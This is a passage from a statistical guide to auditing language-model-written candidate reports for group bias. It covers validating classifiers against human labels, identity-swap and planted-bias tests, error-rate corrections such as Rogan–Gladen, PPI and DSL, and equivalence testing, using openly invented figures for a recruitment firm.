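The table shows what each method could find with suitable input. A particular judge or classifier may still fail on the auditor's reports.

| Kind of bias | Sentence classifier | Language model as judge | Group prediction from words | Word and theme counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Yes | Yes | Only if more common for one group | Only if listed or compared word by word |
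| "Supported" for A, "led" for B | Only if trained on that trait | With many pairs | Yes, if consistent | Yes |
| Facts left out | No | With the notes or the paired report | If one group often loses the same kind of fact | With a list of the facts |
| Order and emphasis | No | With the whole report | No, except repetition | Repetition only |
| Verdict that doesn't fit the evidence | No | With the whole report | Only a consistent difference in verdict words | Only a difference in verdict words |
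| Double standards | No | With both reports | Only if the wording differs consistently | Only if the wording differs consistently |
| Main cost | Labelling a sample to check it | Computing time and labelling a sample | Many reports and careful removal of clues | Choosing the words and checking their context |

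## How should a classifier be tested on the reports before an audit?

The error rates of off-the-shelf bias classifiers on model-written assessments of people are unknown, so an auditor has to measure them on the reports at hand. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from a network whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance is mainly about testing what models can do, not how they tend to behave, and it doesn't specify a sample size. The six steps below adapt the idea to bias audits. The figures for the recruitment firm are again invented.

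### 1. Define the bias and ask whether a sentence can show it

The auditor first writes down which bias the audit should find, in terms that two readers would apply the same way. "Wording that belittles the candidate's work" and "achievements in the notes that the report leaves out" are clear enough, but "gender bias" is too vague. NAAIMES also recommends listing what a test does not cover.

A sentence classifier isn't worth testing further if the auditor is looking for achievements that the reports leave out, because no single sentence can show an omission. NAAIMES warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, which in a bias audit means loaded words rather than missing facts.

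*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that was meant to count false claims by AI agents working in teams. Its judge instead counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. These reports were more common in some conditions than in others, so the error biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model would not have helped.

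At this stage the auditor should also decide what size of gap would matter and whether a higher score would be good or bad for the person described, because the later steps depend on both.

### 2. Have trained people label a gold sample

The gold sample has to come from the audited reports, since the classifier's error rates can change with the language model, the prompt and the type of report. It should include both groups and a few sentences from each of many reports, because sentences from the same report tend to be alike.

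Several trained people then label every sentence. They can see the whole report and the interview notes, but not the classifier's labels. The auditor reports how much they agree, for example using Krippendorff's alpha. If agreement is poor, the definition from step 1 probably needs revising, and error rates based on those labels won't mean much.

Ideally, annotators would label each sentence twice, once on its own and once after reading the report. Suppose they call 81 sentences biased in context but would call only 36 of those biased on their own. A classifier that matched the annotators perfectly on single sentences would have a sensitivity of 44% against the in-context labels. The 45 misses would come from labelling sentences without context, so a better sentence classifier would not prevent them.

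*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an example of current practice, checked a language-model judge against human ratings on 198 outputs. These were a random 5% sample balanced across subjects and user attributes, and each received three human ratings. However, four of the five annotators had co-written the study, and all 198 outputs came from GPT-4o mini, so the check doesn't show how the judge performs on text from other models. The check was still more careful than the common approach described in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), in which researchers use whatever sample is convenient and don't justify its size.

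### 3. Measure sensitivity and specificity for each group

The auditor compares the classifier's labels with the gold labels and calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for groups A and B, because unequal error rates can hide a gap between the groups or create a false one. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists comparing human and machine scores by subgroup among the traditional fairness checks in educational testing. The same people should label both groups' reports, or differences between annotators could look like differences between groups.

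The number of labels needed depends mostly on how rare the bias is. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the standard formula, which at the 95% confidence level is:

sentences to label = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (margin² × share of biased sentences)

Suppose the auditor expects a sensitivity of 0.30 and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Without the last term, the formula gives a sample of about 81 truly biased sentences. If 10% of the sentences about group A are biased, the auditor would need to label about 810 random sentences to find 81 biased ones. The roughly 730 unbiased sentences would be enough to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within 1.6 percentage points. For group B, where only 4% of sentences are biased, the auditor would need to label about 2,020.

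The guide's chart starts at a sensitivity of 0.70 because a less sensitive test may not be worth investigating. By that standard, the firm could reject a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.30 straight away.

### Fewer labels through sampling by score

Most random sentences are unbiased and reveal nothing about sensitivity. The auditor can save work by labelling a larger share of the sentences that the classifier flags. It flags 300 of the 4,000 sentences about A. Labelling 100 of these and 280 of the rest gives the same 10-point margin with 380 labels instead of 810:

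| | All sentences about A | Labelled | Biased among those labelled | Each one represents | Estimated biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 40 | 3.0 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 3,700 | 280 | 21 | 13.2 | 278 |

The auditor must keep the weights in the fifth column when estimating sensitivity. The weighted estimate is 120 ÷ 398, or 30%. Leaving out the weights inflates it to 40 ÷ 61, or 66%, because the sample heavily overrepresents flagged sentences.

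Medical researchers call this error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of the others do. The scan's sensitivity is 91% if only the patients who had a biopsy are counted, but 57% once the same numbers are weighted back to all 500 patients. As the title suggests, weighting does not fully correct the error when the sample contains few misses. The example has only five misses. The firm's sample has 21, and each additional one would add 13 to the estimated number of biased sentences.

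*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, tested sampling by score in a simulation. The bank wanted to know how well a language model found the rare paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, instead of 600 at random, reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The benefit would probably be smaller in an audit, because the bank's model was already good and low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages.

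A weak classifier may give its lowest scores to a whole type of bias, such as faint praise. If the auditor samples almost no low-scoring reports, the sample may contain no examples of that type, and the estimated sensitivity will be too high. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), a paper on database searches, guards against this by giving every record a minimum chance of selection.

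### Why high agreement can mean little

Many studies report only how often a tool and its human checkers agree. When bias is rare, that figure will be high for almost any tool. The firm's classifier correctly labels 88.5% of the sentences about A, but a tool that never flagged anything would correctly label 90% of them.

*BiasAlert* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built on Llama 2 that looks up similar human-labelled examples of bias before it judges a text. The researchers ran it on text that nine language models wrote in response to BOLD prompts, and it flagged between 0% and 7% of each model's completions. They then had three students validate its labels on 40 completions per model. Agreement was above 0.92 for every model, which the researchers present as evidence that the tool is reliable.

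At those rates, 40 completions would typically contain zero to three flags, so a tool that never flagged anything might have reached nearly the same agreement. For GPT-3.5, BiasAlert flagged fewer than 1% of completions, and agreement was 0.96, which means one or two disagreements in 40. If BiasAlert flagged nothing in that sample, every disagreement was a biased completion it missed, and its sensitivity on the sample was zero.

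Telling the students to skip any sentence that was hard to label may also have raised agreement. On two benchmarks where biased sentences were much more common, BiasAlert got only 84% and 70% right. The best evidence for BiasAlert comes from a second check, which used questions about discrimination and stereotypes. It flagged 26% of the answers from Alpaca, and agreement was 0.93, which a tool that never flagged anything could hardly have reached.

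The same problem affects newer models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models can find faulty pairs in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that tests grammar. A panel of models judged 95% of the pairs correctly, compared with 87% for a single human judge. But the panel found only 11% of the faulty pairs, while the human found 47%.

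Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, since they can miss the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones.

Agreement measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, are useful for comparing annotators but less useful for judging a classifier. Collot and colleagues point out that they can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the classifier finds that class well. Sensitivity and specificity, each with its margin of error, are more informative.

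### 4. Swap the group markers in finished reports

In this step, the auditor takes finished reports instead of interview notes, changes only the names, pronouns and other group markers, and runs the classifier on both versions. Both versions give the same assessment of the candidate, so any difference in their scores comes from the classifier. Rickman used a similar test to reject a sentiment classifier, and this test would also have detected the effect of pronouns on the classifier in the medical school study.

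*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses identity swaps to test whether a tool measures the same thing in the same way for every group, a property called measurement invariance.

The test needs no human labels, so the firm can use all 200 reports. Suppose the classifier flags 60 sentences only when the markers indicate group A and 140 only when they indicate group B. Across 8,000 sentences, that makes B's flagged share 1 percentage point higher than A's. In the earlier example, A's flagged share was 1.5 points higher than B's, and the classifier's reaction to the markers would reduce that gap to 0.5 points.

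The auditor should look at the number of changed labels as well as the gap. If 100 sentences changed in each direction, the gap would be zero, but the classifier's labels would still depend on the markers, and other names might produce a gap. Using several names for each group makes this dependence easier to detect.

### 5. Plant bias of known strength

The swap test can't show whether a classifier detects bias, so the auditor also has to check that it reacts when a report actually becomes more biased. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model judges. It treats validity as two separate properties, tests them with two kinds of change to the text, and argues against merging the results into one score.

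The auditor starts with reports in which the annotators found no bias and replaces one sentence in each with progressively more biased versions. People who don't know the intended order should confirm which versions are more biased. The table shows invented results for 100 clean reports.

| Planted wording | Planted sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| "raised the workload with her manager" (original) | 5 of 100 |
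| "kept raising the workload with her manager" | 6 of 100 |
| "complained to her manager about the workload" | 20 of 100 |
| "whined to her manager about the workload" | 55 of 100 |

The weakest wording this classifier detects is "complained". It can't distinguish "kept raising" from the neutral original, so a flat result would be no evidence that the reports are free of such wording.

The auditor can then calculate how much of each wording the audit could detect. Suppose every report on one group contained two "whined" sentences and the other group's reports contained none. The flagged shares would be 7.5% and 5%, and by the earlier formula the audit would need about 37 reports per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two "complained" sentences instead, the shares would be 5.75% and 5%, and the audit would need about 355 reports per group. The firm has 100, so the audit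 would probably detect the first difference and miss the second.

Each kind of bias needs its own test. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in answers to see which ones a language-model judge would miss. With one scoring method, the judge missed all 49 sequence errors but only about half of the 97 errors in final answers. An average over both kinds would have hidden that the judge missed every sequence error.

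A language model can help write the planted versions. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of faults in language-model judges, includes a prompt for adding a named bias to an existing answer while keeping its core information and roughly its length. These limits prevent the classifier from reacting to length or new facts instead of the bias. Because the prompt preserves core information, it is unsuitable for omissions, which an auditor has to create by deleting facts. People should edit the results, because bias written by a chatbot can be unrealistically easy to detect, as it was in the study of AI documentation cards.

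Planted tests can't replace the gold sample, because they only measure how well the classifier detects the kinds of bias that the auditor thought of. The gold sample may also contain kinds that nobody expected.

### 6. Fix the settings before comparing the groups

An auditor choosing among three thresholds, two ways of splitting sentences and three totalling rules (such as flags per sentence, flags per report and average score) has 18 possible results. An auditor who sees them all can pick the least or most striking, perhaps without meaning to. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before collecting data, as best practice.

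The auditor needs some labelled sentences to choose the threshold, and Collot and colleagues advise keeping these separate from the gold sample. Otherwise the threshold will fit chance features of that sample, and the classifier will look better than it is. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split would be a poor use of labels for an off-the-shelf classifier, because leaving only 20 of the 81 biased sentences for the final test would double the margin of error for sensitivity to about 20 points.

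A single threshold usually needs fewer labels than that. Yeste and Rosso set thresholds on random sets of 50 labelled documents, and the classifier's total count was typically within 4.4% of the experts' count. The measured documents resembled the labelled ones, which is another reason to take the tuning sentences from the audited reports.

The sentence splitter needs a check too, because language models often write in headings, bullet points and tables, while news-bias classifiers learned from complete sentences:

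- **Headings.** If "Strengths" counts as a sentence, it adds to the total without any real chance of being biased, so reports with more headings get a lower flagged share.
- **Bullet points.** A splitter that looks for full stops may join ten bullet points into one long sentence, which can get only one flag.
- **Tables.** Cells may reach the classifier as fragments such as "Communication 3/5", which are unlike anything in its training data.
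- **Length limits.** Classifiers based on BERT or RoBERTa usually accept at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and some scripts drop the rest without warning. An auditor who scores whole reports could lose the final recommendation this way.

These faults can create or hide a gap if the language model uses more bullet points for one group than for another. The auditor should read the splitter's output for about 20 reports from each group and compare the number of pieces with a hand count, ideally before the classifier scores anything.

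### Is the classifier still cheap?

In the firm's case, all this labelling largely removes the main reason for using a classifier. The table is based on three people labelling each sentence, at the BABE annotators' pace of 40 sentences an hour and pay of 15 euros an hour. Labelling with the whole report in view would take longer.

| Task | Sentences | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Label every sentence | 8,000 | 9,000 |
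| Test the classifier on random sentences from both groups | 2,830 | 3,180 |
| Test it on sentences sampled by score | 1,170 | 1,320 |
| Compare the groups by human labels alone | 560 | 630 |

The last row uses the earlier figure of 280 sentences per group, which was calculated for a perfect classifier but also applies to human annotators if their majority labels count as correct. The firm could therefore answer its question with human labels alone for less than half the cost of testing the classifier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the same two uses of human labels, measuring a judge's errors and estimating the answer directly, and finds that the better choice depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

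A classifier is better value if it is accurate and the firm uses it often. RAND, an American research institute, found that automated grading cost over a thousand times less than non-expert human graders and was sometimes at least as accurate. A firm that audits thousands of reports every month could spread the cost of one thorough test over many audits, and label a smaller gold sample whenever the language model or the prompt changes. After the test, the auditor can also use the human labels to correct the classifier's totals. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes treating human ratings as the main measurement and machine ratings as a cheap supplement, and gives formulas for how many of each to collect.

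IMDA, a Singapore government agency, similarly says in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that automated evaluators should supplement rather than replace expert judgement, especially when the stakes are high.

An auditor with little money can save some by leaving the gold sample until last. Defining the bias, swapping markers and planting bias take far less labelling, and a classifier that fails any of these tests doesn't need a gold sample. An auditor who can't afford one can still use the classifier to pick out sentences for people to read, but shouldn't use its totals to compare the groups.

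## How should the results be corrected, and when does a flat result show equal treatment?

An auditor who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity on the audited reports can estimate the share of sentences that are really biased from the share the classifier flagged. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

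### The Rogan–Gladen correction

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the correction by rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged share to give the true share:

corrected share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. In the recruitment example it is 5%, and the divisor is 0.25:

group A: (7.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.25 = 10%

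group B: (6.0% − 5%) ÷ 0.25 = 4%

This recovers the true gap of six points, but dividing by 0.25 also multiplies the chance variation by four. With 4,000 sentences per group, the flagged gap of 1.5 points has a margin of error of 1.1 points, so the corrected gap has a margin of error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.4 points. The correction gives a better estimate of the gap's size but adds no evidence that a gap exists.

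Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the sentences as independent and the error rates as exactly known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Leaving out small adjustments, the standard error of one group's corrected share is:

√[f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp) ÷ u + p² × se(1 − se) ÷ b] ÷ (se + sp − 1)

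Here f is the flagged share, n the number of sentences, p the corrected share, and se and sp the sensitivity and specificity. The gold sample contains u unbiased and b biased sentences. The table uses the formula with the random gold sample sizes worked out earlier, 810 sentences about A and 2,020 about B, and a correlation of 0.05 between sentences in the same report.

| What the calculation includes | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
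|---|---|
| Chance variation among independent sentences | 1.6 to 10.4 |
| Also the similarity of sentences in a report | −1.6 to 13.6 |
| Also the uncertainty in each group's error rates | −5.0 to 17.0 |
| Human labels from the gold samples, without the classifier | 3.3 to 8.7 |

The firm would get its most precise answer by ignoring the classifier and comparing the 2,830 human labels that it collected to test it.

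A better classifier can reverse this. By the paper's formula, if 10% of sentences are biased and sensitivity equals specificity, both must be at least 93% for the corrected total to be more precise than the gold sample alone. If half the sentences are biased, 85% is enough. In the paper's analysis of seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, human labels alone were more precise than the correction for all seven. The correction did better on an easier benchmark.

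An auditor can also calculate the interval by simulation, without estimating the correlation between sentences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes such a procedure for comments on scientific papers. In a version adapted to swapped pairs, the computer draws 100 pairs of reports at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the flagged shares. It then draws new values for sensitivity and specificity that fit the gold sample and applies the correction. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the corrected gaps form the interval.

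### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't convert the human labels into error rates. It measures how far off the classifier's total is on the labelled sentences and shifts the total for all sentences by that amount. For a simple share, the estimator by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is:

PPI estimate = flagged share of all sentences + (biased share of labelled sentences − flagged share of labelled sentences)

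Suppose the classifier flags 7.5% of all sentences about A. In a random sample of those sentences, people call 10% biased and the classifier flags 7%. The corrected estimate is 7.5 + (10 − 7) = 10.5%. This is higher than the sample's 10% because the sample contained slightly fewer flags than the reports as a whole, and so probably slightly less bias.

PPI is more precise than human labels alone only if the classifier's errors vary less than the labels do. In the recruitment example the errors vary more (a variance of 0.114, compared with 0.090 for the labels), so adding the classifier would make the interval at least 13% wider.

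A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the classifier a weight, w:

tuned estimate = biased share of labelled sentences + w × (flagged share of all sentences − flagged share of labelled sentences)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a well-chosen weight guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one based on human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.32, which gives an estimate of 10.2%. Even with unlimited machine labels, this classifier would improve precision only as much as adding 9% more human labels. If bias-detector were as accurate on candidate reports as on BABE, the gain would be equivalent to adding about 55% more human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how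 many human labels an audit needs.

### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning (DSL), a method for regressions on text labels. An auditor could use it, for example, to compare groups while adjusting for the type of job.

1. The auditor gives every sentence a known chance of human labelling, which can vary but must never be zero, and draws the sample.
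2. A small model learns to predict the human labels from the classifier's output and any other useful information. Its predictions for each part of the data come from training on the other parts.
3. Each labelled sentence gets a corrected label, and the others keep their prediction.
4. The auditor compares the groups using these values.

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of human labelling

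In the earlier example of sampling by score, people labelled 280 of the 3,700 unflagged sentences about A, so each sentence had a 7.6% chance of being labelled. Suppose the model predicts 0.075 for all of them. A labelled sentence then gets 0.075 + 0.925 ÷ 0.076, or about 12.3, if people call it biased, and about −0.9 if they call it unbiased. The values aren't meaningful for single sentences, but in a large sample their average is accurate, however poor the predictions are.

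Raw labels offer no such protection. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression result only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on real data with 100 human labels. On a toxicity dataset, a language model got only 57% of the labels right, and the total from its raw labels was off by about 35 points. DSL removed that systematic error, but its estimates were still typically off by 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a misinformation dataset where the labels were 78% accurate, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

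Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL and PPI on product reviews, British newspaper articles, short biographies and German tweets, with labels from BERT and three large language models. For each method, they measured how close the regression results came to those obtained when humans labelled every text.

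On average, PPI came closer than a small set of human labels alone, and DSL usually came closer still. But on the newspaper articles, DSL did worse than either at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They used at least 200 human labels because PPI and DSL became unstable with fewer. An audit may need more, since their datasets were balanced between two classes, while 200 random sentences about group A would include only about 20 biased ones.

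All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for bias. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to cases where two annotators label a random sample and an expert settles the label for a random part of it. When the annotators' labels were informative, their method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The result still depends on how well the expert defines bias.

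### When the corrections fail

Correcting results with error rates measured on other text can produce impossible values. If the firm corrected its totals with bias-detector's error rates on BABE (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.92), the biased share would be −0.7% for A and −2.8% for B. A negative share is a warning that the error rates don't fit the text, but some software replaces it with zero, which hides the problem.

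Too few labels can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film dataset from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a gold sample whose share of biased sentences differs from that in the audited reports, provided that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is an advantage over PPI and DSL, which need a sample drawn from the audited reports with known sampling probabilities.

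Errors that differ between groups are harder to notice. In the earlier example, specificity was 0.95 for A and 0.935 for B, and the flagged shares were 7.5% and 7.44%. Correcting both shares with A's error rates gives 10% and 9.8%, which still hides the six-point gap and makes the result look more trustworthy than before. Correcting each share with its own group's error rates gives 10% and 4%.

Correcting both models with the same error rates can also make a wrong answer worse. In the biology comparison by Fiedler, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points, but one judge's marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave a gap close to zero, with an interval from −64 to 53. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval did not include the true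 value.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how a good overall score can hide unequal errors. The study asked language models about invented films, cities and scientists, then put different kinds of pressure on them, while an automatic scorer counted unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. With only 48 answers per type, some of this spread could be due to chance. When another language model rated 300 matched cases, one difference between prompts shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3.

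In a second comparison, the difference was 11.3 points using the scorer and 7.0 using the direct ratings. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton therefore recommends checking the comparison itself on matched cases. In a bias audit, people would label both reports in a sample of swapped pairs, and the auditor would compare the gap in their labels with the gap in the classifier's flags on the same pairs. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which of its figures was right.

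The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot usefully correct results from a classifier near chance, because the divisor approaches zero and the intervals become enormous. PPI++ works better here because the weight it puts on the classifier's output also approaches zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

When a tool flags nothing, its results contain no signal to correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering chatbot whose automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only to technical failures and did not use the scores from the language-model judge, so it would have passed the conversations whatever those scores were. An auditor who gets zero flags for both groups should first make sure that the pipeline can produce a flag.

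Correction can't account for anything the labels don't measure. If the human labelers and the classifier both judge single sentences, the corrected gap still won't reflect omitted facts or double standards.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no gap. A non-significant result can mean that the groups are treated alike, or that the audit was too small or the classifier too weak to detect a difference. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that an effect is absent.

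Suppose the recruitment firm audits 40 reports per group, and the classifier flags 6.5% of the 1,600 sentences in each. The corrected share is 6% for both, and the gap is zero. Its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.065 × 0.935 ÷ 1,600) ÷ 0.25 = 6.8 points

The interval runs from −6.8 to 6.8 points, so this flat result does not rule out the six-point gap from the original example. If sentences within a report have a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens to ±11.7 points.

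An equivalence test assumes there is a meaningful gap unless the data show otherwise. The auditor sets a margin beforehand, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a gap at or above the margin and one against a gap at or below its negative. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), passing both at the 5% level means the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, and vice versa. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval.

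In the 40-report example, the 90% interval is ±5.7 points if the sentences are independent, which would just fit inside a six-point margin. Allowing for similar sentences widens it to ±9.9 points, too wide for that margin. With either interval, a firm that would object to a six-point gap should set a smaller margin.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies equivalence tests to insurance prices and allows three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The table shows how a simple version with a three-point margin could work for the firm. The intervals in the first three rows are invented.

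| Corrected gap, in points | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Pass |
| 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Pass, although the gap is statistically significant |
| 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.5 | Fail |
| 0.0 (the 40-report audit) | −9.9 to 9.9 | Insufficient information |

Passing takes a lot of data when the classifier is weak. If the true gap is zero, an audit with independent sentences has an 80% chance of passing with roughly this many:

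sentences per group ≈ 17.1 × f × (1 − f) ÷ [margin × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)]²

If the flagged share, f, is 6.5% and the margin is three points, this requires about 18,500 sentences, or 460 reports, per group. With human labels, it would take about 1,070 sentences, or 27 reports. Both numbers would be higher if sentences in the same report resembled each other.

An auditor who sets the margin after seeing the results can make almost any audit pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats limits calculated from the data as showing which effects the study excludes, not as proof of equivalence. The firm could likewise report that its audit makes gaps above about ten points unlikely, which is true but not reassuring, because a gap of nearly ten points could remain.

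The margin also has to correspond to a meaningful difference on the scale used. With a margin of 0.02 on Regard's scale, Gemma's gap of 0.0069 in Rickman's study would have easily passed an equivalence test, even though its summaries left out more of women's health problems than of men's. Equivalence on a measure is evidence of equal treatment only if unequal treatment would have changed the measure, which the tests with planted bias check.

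### What an audit report should state

The list below adapts the reporting advice of Fiedler and Crayton to bias audits.

- What counted as bias, and which kinds the method could not detect, such as missing facts.
- The language model, prompt, classifier, threshold and sentence splitter, with version numbers.
- How many reports and sentences each group had, and whether they came from swapped pairs.
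- The flagged share for each group before any correction.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each group, with intervals. Readers also need to know how many sentences people labelled, how the auditor chose them and how far the annotators agreed.
- How the classifier responded to swapped names and pronouns, and the weakest planted bias it detected.
- The correction used, whether both groups shared the same error rates, and the corrected gap.
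- The interval for that gap, and whether it allows for similar sentences within reports and for uncertain error rates.
- The margin, the reason for it and the date the auditor set it.
- Results for any breakdowns planned in advance, such as by occupation.

For the audit of 40 reports per group, this conclusion would not be justified:

> The classifier flagged 6.5% of sentences in both groups' reports, which shows that the language model treats the groups equally.

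This one would be, if the firm had set its three-point margin beforehand and had good evidence that the classifier's error rates were the same for both groups:

> We found no difference in biased wording, but the 95% interval for the corrected gap runs from about −12 to 12 points, so we cannot rule out a gap larger than our three-point margin. We did not test for missing facts or double standards.
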